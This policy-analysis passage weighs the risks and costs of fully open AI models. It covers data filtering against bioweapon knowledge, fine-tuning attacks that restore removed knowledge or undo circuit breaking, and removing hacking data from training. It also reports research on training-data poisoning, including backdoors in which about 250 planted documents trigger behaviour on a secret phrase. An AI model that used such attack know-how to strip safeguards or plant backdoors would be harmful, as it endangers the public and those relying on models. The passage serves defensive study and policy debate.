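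Releasing training data can add more risk when the text was never public. If a developer published training examples that it had paid virologists to write, the release would put new expert knowledge online. Such collections are tiny compared with a web crawl, so the developer could keep them private and still publish nearly everything else.

### Removing dangerous text before training

A developer can also remove dangerous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for knowledge related to biological weapons. The team, mostly from EleutherAI and AISI, filtered public web text in two stages:

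1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data, which was true of about 92% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated whether each one contained the unwanted knowledge.

The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged, which came to 8.4% of pretraining documents. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

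The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model is never shown the choices together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model in general knowledge and common sense.

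For open weights, the more important test was whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance. They also tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen topic. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' lack of this knowledge.

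However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when it finds a document with a search tool, because a person could find it too. That is less reassuring now that agents can read and combine hundreds of papers.

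The team also says that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could continue at little cost. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, publishing a specialist collection of this kind would remove one of the main obstacles to undoing the filter. WMDP's makers share their biology documents only with people who register.

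The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering works less well on behaviour than on facts. Two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a filter can catch, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from text almost anywhere in the data.

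The method lets fully open developers publish every document the model was trained on and hold back only the ones they removed, so they don't have to choose between safety and openness.

### What a published filter gives away

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution. But they released their filtering code, and the web collection they started from was already public. A determined person could probably recover many of the removed documents, so a published filter helps identify material that experts considered dangerous.

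However, this filter is only a rough guide to dangerous material. The team deliberately removed too much to avoid missing anything. When they applied the classifier to text from the last part of training, it cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged. The removed documents therefore include a lot of ordinary biology, and most people lack the expertise to pick out anything useful for a weapon.

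A more precise filter would be more revealing. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to improve, which would strengthen the case for sharing the removed documents and the classifier only with vetted researchers. Developers could still publish a description of the filter, the share of text it removed and the test results.

O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or whether the filtering worked. When developers keep these details secret, outsiders can't point out what a filter missed.

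### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot has since tried something similar on a far stronger model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
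|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points it would otherwise have gained over K3. The released version still solves well over twice as many tasks as K3.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's ability to hack grew steadily with post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the ability to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

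Two things likely explain why this worked less well than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, so a model that becomes much better at writing and testing code also becomes better at hacking. Moonshot also started late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with more post-training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

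Outsiders can't tell which reason matters more. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published K3's weights and its method of collecting data, but not the datasets. Nobody else can see what the company removed from K3.1 Pro's data, check whether it missed anything or try removing more. Only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%.

They can, however, test the released model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot defended the release by saying that it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and on its own test K3.1 Pro is slightly behind DeepSeek's model, but AISI's result suggests that K3.1 Pro did extend it. Moonshot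 also defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, which fits AISI's comparison reasonably well.

Publishing the data would therefore help outsiders learn why the removal achieved so little and how to improve it, though they don't need the data to assess how dangerous the model is.

### Training a model without safeguards

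A published recipe makes it cheaper to train a new model, including one that never refuses a request. But it is much easier for an attacker to remove the safeguards from a finished open-weight model.

The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 34 chip-hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000, almost 600 times as many, to train a model of the same size from scratch on the same number of tokens. An attacker who trained from scratch with Olmo's recipe would also end up with a weaker model than Kimi, which anyone can download. The recipe therefore adds almost nothing for most attackers.

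A good training recipe would matter more if developers of all the strongest open-weight models filtered their pretraining data well. Someone who wanted the missing knowledge might then have to pretrain a model on data that includes the dangerous text, and the recipe would save them many failed attempts. They would still need 10,000 leading chips for about eight days to train at the scale of Marin's 535B model, and someone else would probably notice a cluster of that size. A government that can afford one can also hire engineers who know how to use it, so the recipe would save it some time and money but wouldn't give it a new ability.

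Post-training tasks are a more realistic concern. Moonshot's account suggests that practice on security tasks makes a model better at hacking. A published set of such tasks with automatic graders would be small enough to share easily, and people could use it to train models much stronger than the one it was released with. For example, an attacker could use an American non-profit's tasks to improve Kimi.

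How much this would add is uncertain. In Moonshot's comparison, the combined effect of its security data was 9.5 points, for a model that was already good at programming. Reinforcement learning on a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters also takes a large cluster and considerable skill. The same tasks would also help defenders train models to find and fix flaws. Still, tasks that reward a model for writing working attacks are among the few kinds of training data that a fully open developer has good reason to keep private. If the developer keeps them private and also leaves them out of training, as Moonshot did with its security tasks, its model can remain fully open.

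### Tampering with known sources

When a developer names its training data sources, it also tells people where to plant malicious text. An attacker might want future models to give false answers on some subject or to behave differently when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

Researchers have shown that attackers could, in principle, tamper with a model's training data. In 2023 a team led by Nicholas Carlini found that it could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets for about $60. Both datasets were lists of links, and whoever controls a linked page can change what later users download. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number needed was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion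 parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more text.

Published data adds only part of this risk, because closed developers also train on the public web, and anyone can guess that they use Wikipedia and popular code sites. A fully open release confirms the sources and lets attackers study the filter that planted text would have to pass. An attack can also spread when others reuse the data. AMD's engineers and the Japanese SwaFlow team both trained models on Ai2's data, so one successful attack on it could have affected models from three organisations.

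An attacker can't change a dataset that people have already downloaded, so they have to target the next version. Developers can also publish a digital fingerprint of every file so that users can detect later changes. This protects fixed copies well, but it is harder to apply to a list of links, because honest website owners change their pages too. The planted text would then have to survive duplicate removal, filtering and post-training. Making a model write gibberish is also much easier than making it mislead people without their noticing, and the attack is useful only if somebody relies on the model for something important, which few people do with Olmo today.

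Released training data helps most after someone has noticed a problem. If a user reports that a phrase makes an Olmo model misbehave, anyone can search the data for it, find the source and warn other developers who used the same text. Users of an open-weight model can only report the fault and hope that its developer investigates. Finding planted text before it causes trouble is much harder. Goodfire's method detected the goblins that its researchers had planted, but they had altered about 5% of the examples. A few hundred documents among more than a billion would be much harder to spot.

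### The case for restricting open releases

Lambert's main fear is a political reaction to open models. In November 2026 he wrote that the United States had been one strong Chinese open-weight model away from a crisis since the summer. He expects "sloppy regulation" from the states first and then from the federal government. He also thinks someone will eventually use a popular Chinese open-weight model in a major hack. A law written in response could easily apply to any model with downloadable weights, including Olmo and Marin. Lambert says the likely harms of restrictions include less safety research, and that restrictions would be much easier to introduce than to undo.

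Critics of open models have a serious argument, which Lambert summed up in *Interconnects* in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. They feared that the world's computer systems would not be ready when an open-weight model of that strength appeared, and that many groups would then use it for attacks. Lambert called this fearmongering and argued that a broad restriction could leave defenders less prepared.

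The critics' argument has grown stronger since then. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and its latest results suggest this gap has broadly held. Defenders can use closed models during those months to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models that nobody monitors. But many organisations take longer than that to update their systems, and nobody can withdraw the weights if the damage is worse than expected. This is the best current case for restricting some releases, and it doesn't depend on speculation about distant future models.

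The case for restricting only American developers is weaker. As long as anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, blocking a less capable American model prevents very little harm. Supporters of restrictions can answer that somebody has to stop first, and that small additions to risk accumulate. That answer is reasonable for a model that would match or beat the best one available, but it has little force for one that is far behind.

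Olmo and Marin's finished models are far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker would have no reason to choose Olmo, so its weights add practically no risk of this kind. Publishing its data adds a little through the routes described above, mainly by giving people sources to tamper with. But *Deep Ignorance* could show other developers exactly how to filter their data only because it used a public corpus. A rule that stopped data releases would do more harm than good.

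Marin's 535B model is a less obvious case, because nobody can know how well it will hack until the team has post-trained it. It has about a fifth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so it is unlikely to turn out dangerously good at hacking. But size is an unreliable guide to hacking ability, since K3.1 Pro has roughly as many parameters as K3 and solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks.

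For this reason, a rule should depend on what a model can do in tests, not on how much of it the developer publishes or how large it is. Bengio and colleagues say that developers should assess the risks of an open-weight model before release, including what it can do after someone has fine-tuned it and removed its protections. A weak model would pass quickly, and Ai2 could go on publishing everything. If a leading American model of the kind the ATOM Project wants were as good at hacking as the best closed models, its developer might have to delay releasing the weights, whatever it decided about the data.

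## What fully open models cost and who pays

A developer will face that decision only if somebody pays for a leading American model. The cost includes the final training run, the experiments before it, staff, post-training data and the work of publishing everything. Marin's 535B model is a good model for estimating this cost because its developers have disclosed its size, the amount of training text and the chips they used.

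### The final training run

To predict a token, a model does about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. The total for a training run is therefore roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For Marin's model, that is 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²), or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Huxiu gives 2.7 × 10²⁴, probably because Marin originally planned to use 18.75 trillion tokens and because the rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another.

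If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the run needs:

2.5 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 1.7 million chip-hours

Estimating the run's cost requires assuming a price per chip-hour. Goodfire's researchers used $2.50 for an H100 in their estimates, and Ai2's Olmo 3 team used $2. At those rates, the run costs between $3.5 million and $4.3 million, and each extra dollar per hour adds $1.7 million. Lambert wrote in November 2026 that computing power was in very short supply, so a new customer might well pay more.

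Marin used newer NVIDIA chips, 792 of them in 11 systems of 72. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that the run reached only 21.5% of the chips' theoretical speed. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, which lose time sending tokens to one another. These chips are about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each still did about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate the run should have taken 73 days, and it took around eleven weeks, so the published figures are consistent. Eleven weeks on 792 chips is about 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $7.3 million even at $5 an hour.

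A laboratory with little money can't simply use fewer chips and wait longer. Wojdyla calculates that the weights and the other numbers needed to update them take up almost 8 terabytes. One chip holds less than 0.2 terabytes, so training would need at least 44 chips, and with only 44 it would take more than three and a half years.

### Experiments and the ATOM budget

The final training run is often the smaller part of the computing bill. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work accounts for 82% of a training effort in some cases, leaving 18% for the final run. The whole effort then costs about 5.6 times as much as the final run. At that ratio, Marin's total would be about $24 million, compared with $4.3 million for the final run alone.

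Marin probably spent much less than that. Its rehearsals with four small models used about 1% of the final run's computing power. Held describes just over 1,000 more small runs, which the team used to decide how often to sample each kind of text. The largest preparatory runs produced the biggest Delphi model, the 129-billion-parameter model and Snowball. Each took about 10²³ operations, and together they used about an eighth as much computing as the final run. Ai2's figure comes from its internal research, and Ai2 has some interest in a high number because it argues that closed companies waste this exploratory work by keeping it secret. Marin's experiments probably cost between $0.5 million and $20 million.

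The 10,000 chips the ATOM Project requests would provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, about fifty times what Marin's final run needed. At the same rates, that would cost between $175 million and $219 million. Lambert's minimum of $100 million, reported by Slashdot, would pay for only five and a half months at $2.50 per chip-hour.

The difference between $4 million and $100 million or more is mainly that the smaller sum pays for a single training run that works the first time, by a team that already knows which design to use, while the larger sum pays for repeated attempts and post-training. A government that budgeted $4 million for a leading model would get one attempt, with no experiments beforehand.

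### Staff, data and publication

Hall writes that Marin has grown from one full-time employee to ten since joining Open Athena. Ai2's advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers a postdoctoral researcher $159,650 a year. Ten people on that salary would cost $1.6 million a year, and the fifty to two hundred that an ATOM laboratory might employ would cost between $8 million and $32 million. These minimums leave out benefits and offices, and engineers who have already trained large models can ask for far more.

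The cost of post-training tasks is harder to estimate. If a researcher on the same salary, about $80 an hour, needs one working day to build and check a task, ten thousand tasks would cost $6.4 million, more than the H100 estimate for the final run. One day per task is a guess, but skilled people have to do this work, so cheaper chips won't reduce the cost much. A developer also needs software to train on the tasks. Feuer notes that the open-source versions are immature and that other new laboratories hire large engineering teams to build their own.

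Publishing costs little by comparison. Every developer has to filter text and remove duplicates whether or not it releases the data, so that work isn't a cost of openness. A legal review of Marin's 152 datasets would cost $760,000 if a lawyer spent ten hours on each at $500 an hour. Storing 18 trillion tokens, which take up 72 terabytes at about four bytes each, would cost roughly $17,000 a year at two cents per gigabyte per month. Checkpoints can need more space than text, since one copy of the 535B model's weights takes about 1.1 terabytes and a series may contain hundreds. Marin also saves money by leaving most of its source data with the laboratories that made it.

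The table puts these estimates together for a model like Marin's.

| Cost | Estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $3.5M to $4.3M | 1.7 million H100-hours at $2 to $2.50 |
| Earlier experiments | $0.5M to $20M | From an eighth of the final run to Ai2's 82% of the total |
| Staff | $1.6M a year | Ten people on a postdoctoral salary |
| Post-training tasks | $6.4M | 10,000 tasks at one working day each |
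| Legal review | $0.8M | 152 datasets at ten hours each |
| Storage | Under $0.1M a year | The text and 100 checkpoints |

The estimated total, excluding computing for post-training, is between $13 million and $33 million. Arcee spent $20 million on four open-weight models, which is in the same range and suggests the estimate is plausible. Legal review and storage cost less than $1 million, or about 3% to 7% of the total.

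Openness has larger costs that don't appear in the table. The developer risks a copyright claim that could exceed the whole budget. It also can't charge for a model, data and recipe that it lets anyone use freely, so someone else has to fund the work. By contrast, Amazon and Moonshot can ask large users of their open-weight models for a share of revenue, though Lambert says nobody outside these companies knows yet whether such licences bring in much.

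### Who pays now

The main grants and gifts to the two American non-profits are as follows.

| Payer | Recipient | Contribution | Purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Ai2 | $75M | Open AI models for science, over five years |
| NVIDIA | Ai2 | $77M | The same project |
| Fund for Science and Technology | Ai2 | Main general support | Moving to grants for specific proposals |
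| Google | Ai2 | About $5M, plus $1.8M in cloud credits | A climate model |
| Open Athena | Marin | Salaries of the full-time engineers | Continuing |
| Google's TPU Research Cloud | Marin | Use of Google's own AI chips | Earlier models, including Snowball |
| Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation | Marin | Use of NVIDIA chips | About a year, starting with the 535B run |

The NSF and NVIDIA award to Ai2 comes to about $30 million a year if Ai2 spends it evenly. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 1,400 H100s year-round and leave nothing for salaries, so it is much too small for the ATOM Project's plan. The award also has to pay for more than Olmo. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists coding agents, a research agent and models that understand video among the project's results, and names partners at four universities. In May 2026 Ai2 announced that the project's own cluster of NVIDIA B300 chips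 was coming into use. Those chips should remain useful for several years, which makes the cluster the most secure computing supply either group has.

Ai2's general funding is less secure. Its main donor, the Fund for Science and Technology, is a $3.1 billion foundation that carries out the wishes of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported in March 2026 that the fund was replacing its annual support with grants for specific proposals. Unnamed people with knowledge of the plans expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its own strategy. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

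Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, left for Microsoft that month, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo; Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's image and video models; and Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes Farhadi as the leader of Microsoft's Superintelligence team. According to Hilf, Farhadi wanted to work at a scale where companies spend billions of dollars a year, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was a good use of charitable money. Hilf's doubt is reasonable, because even $33 million for one large model would take more than a year's worth of the NSF and NVIDIA award.

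Ai2 has not given up on Olmo, however. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original team, returned to lead its research and said in May that the plans included larger-scale pretraining. On 30 November Ai2 wrote that its commitment to making AI research broadly accessible "remains unchanged", but the announcement did not mention funding or a larger Olmo.

Some of Ai2's newest work leans towards applications. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Ai2 will use Google's money to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. The advertised postdoctoral researcher will adapt open language models such as Olmo to data from brain cells. Such projects give Ai2 a reason to keep a good Olmo model available, but don't require a much larger one. If the fund changes its priorities as GeekWire's sources expect, the Olmo programme will most likely shrink, serving scientists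 well but falling further behind the leading open-weight models.

### Marin's gifts

Marin has depended on donated chips from the start. Google first gave the project 512 cores of its AI chips, called TPUs. Marin 32B began on spare Google chips that the company could take back whenever it needed them. This arrangement saved the project rent but made more work for its one full-time engineer.

In September 2026 Open Athena announced the Huang Foundation's gift. It gave no dollar value, but Hall says the gift supports Marin's computing for the coming year. If the foundation pays for 792 chips throughout that year, the gift amounts to about 6.9 million chip-hours. That would be worth $17 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and $35 million at $5, several times the cost of the pretraining run. The remainder would help Marin post-train the model, which it still has to do.

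Moving from Google's chips to NVIDIA's also took work, since the team had to rewrite its training software. A project that changes donors every year may have to do this repeatedly. By employing the engineers, Open Athena therefore contributes more than their salaries, because it keeps together the people who can move the project to whatever chips it gets next.

### Dependence on Jensen Huang

NVIDIA provides half of the award behind Ai2's new cluster, and the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive pays for Marin's chips. The company also releases much of the text that other open developers train on. A change of plans at NVIDIA could therefore affect Ai2, Marin and the supply of open data at once.

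This nearly happened in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Lambert expected NVIDIA's support for open models to fade because he saw them as one of Huang's personal bets. When NVIDIA reported its results the following week, the board ruled out Huang's return. But on 22 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him, and NVIDIA announced the decision the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026).

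Lambert's prediction now looks too gloomy, at least for the near future. NVIDIA announced its Nemotron 4 Super model on 1 December, and Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were already calling the episode "Jensen's blip". The Huang Foundation is separate from the company, and Marin had finished pretraining a week before the resignation. But Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reports that a committee of independent directors is still investigating. Even if it clears Huang, two non-profits and a good part of the country's open data will still depend on decisions at one company.

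### Money or talent

Lambert quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel on why nobody in the United States has spent a few billion dollars to beat Kimi: "It's not money, it's talent, man." Patel says most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are scattered across about a hundred start-ups. He adds that DeepMind, Meta and xAI have regularly fallen behind the leading Chinese laboratories despite spending more.

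That last point supports only half of his claim. It shows that money isn't enough, but talent evidently isn't enough either, since DeepMind and Meta are on his own list of places with the best people. He also says that a lab without an advantage in scale won't win. On this view, a rich lab can partly make up for weaker staff with more chips, which makes money more important than he suggests.

Funding also affects hiring, because researchers want computing power as well as pay. According to Hilf, Farhadi left Ai2 partly to work at a scale that large companies can afford. A non-profit that can offer researchers only a few hundred chips will keep losing some of its staff however well it pays, and would find it easier to hire if it had 10,000.

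Marin's experience weakens the talent objection for more modest projects. Ten people trained a 535-billion-parameter model on schedule, and Hall credits important work on the data and training software to someone who had joined only weeks earlier. Marin also gives its engineers a public record of what each of them did, which closed companies rarely can. That record helps Marin recruit, but it also helps Microsoft identify people to hire.

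A fully open model good enough for most of the research described earlier needs tens of millions of dollars and a small, capable team. One that beats Kimi K3.1 Pro probably needs hundreds of millions, and Patel is right that the team would be very hard to assemble.

### What the payers want

Lambert gives two related reasons for chipmakers to support open models. NVIDIA doesn't want a few large AI companies to buy most of its chips, because they could start designing their own instead. Chipmakers in general also benefit when good models are cheap and plentiful, because customers have more money left for chips. He thinks Amazon, which also makes chips, is following the same strategy with Ergo.

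Amazon and NVIDIA have different incentives to release training data, though. Amazon benefits when customers run Ergo in its data centres, which requires only the weights. NVIDIA also sells chips to people who train new models, which probably explains why it releases so much data while Amazon releases none. But NVIDIA's competitors can use that data too. AMD trained Instella-MoE on text that came largely from NVIDIA, then used the model to promote its own chips. If that became common, NVIDIA might share less.

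The NSF has the best reason to pay for full openness, because its purpose is to support science that others can check and build on. Ai2 argues that a closed company's experiments produce one product, while published experiments save other laboratories from repeating them. If exploration takes 82% of the effort, a second team could in principle avoid most of its costs, but it would save less in practice because a new design needs its own experiments. But a government agency can lose interest when priorities change, and a five-year award is half the ten years Lambert thinks some research needs.

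Philanthropists can decide faster and attach fewer conditions. The Huang Foundation gave ten people the chips for a model far larger than anything they had trained before, which a government panel might have considered reckless. But foundations can change direction just as quickly, and Ai2 may soon face such a change. A sensible developer would seek all three kinds of funder, so that losing one wouldn't stop its work.

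### Who would pay for the data

Developers of fully open models can get chips donated more easily than data. A chipmaker can supply hardware well below the market price and get publicity from the model trained on it, but nobody has a large stock of post-training tasks to donate.

Each laboratory also has good reason to wait for another to pay. Suppose a set of tasks costs $6.4 million to make and ten laboratories would each gain $2 million from using it. Together they would gain $20 million, but a laboratory that paid for the set alone would lose $4.4 million. Public tasks therefore need a funder that cares about the total benefit, and the NSF is the obvious one.

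Some public money already funds data. Ai2 released nine new datasets with its Molmo 2 video models, which it built under the NSF project. Setting aside 5% of the $152 million award, or $7.6 million, would pay for about 12,000 tasks at the price assumed above. That would give academic groups a substantial shared collection to start from, though it wouldn't match what the leading companies have.

Trillium Labs, Lambert's new non-profit, could be a good place to build open environments for reinforcement learning, which Lambert lists among the questions researchers most neglect in his summary of recent talks. A group that specialises in post-training could also serve Ai2, Marin and university teams without favouring any one model. Trillium would still need a donor willing to pay people to write and check tasks, which is much less glamorous than paying for the largest open training run in history.

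A donor could instead buy existing tasks from data brokers and publish them. But a broker that expects to sell the same set to five laboratories will want up to five times the usual price, because nobody will buy the set once it is public. Old tasks should be cheaper, because the leading models learn very little from tasks they already solve reliably. A model like Snowball could still learn from them. Brokers and closed laboratories may hold many such tasks, and a donor could get a useful public collection by asking for those first.
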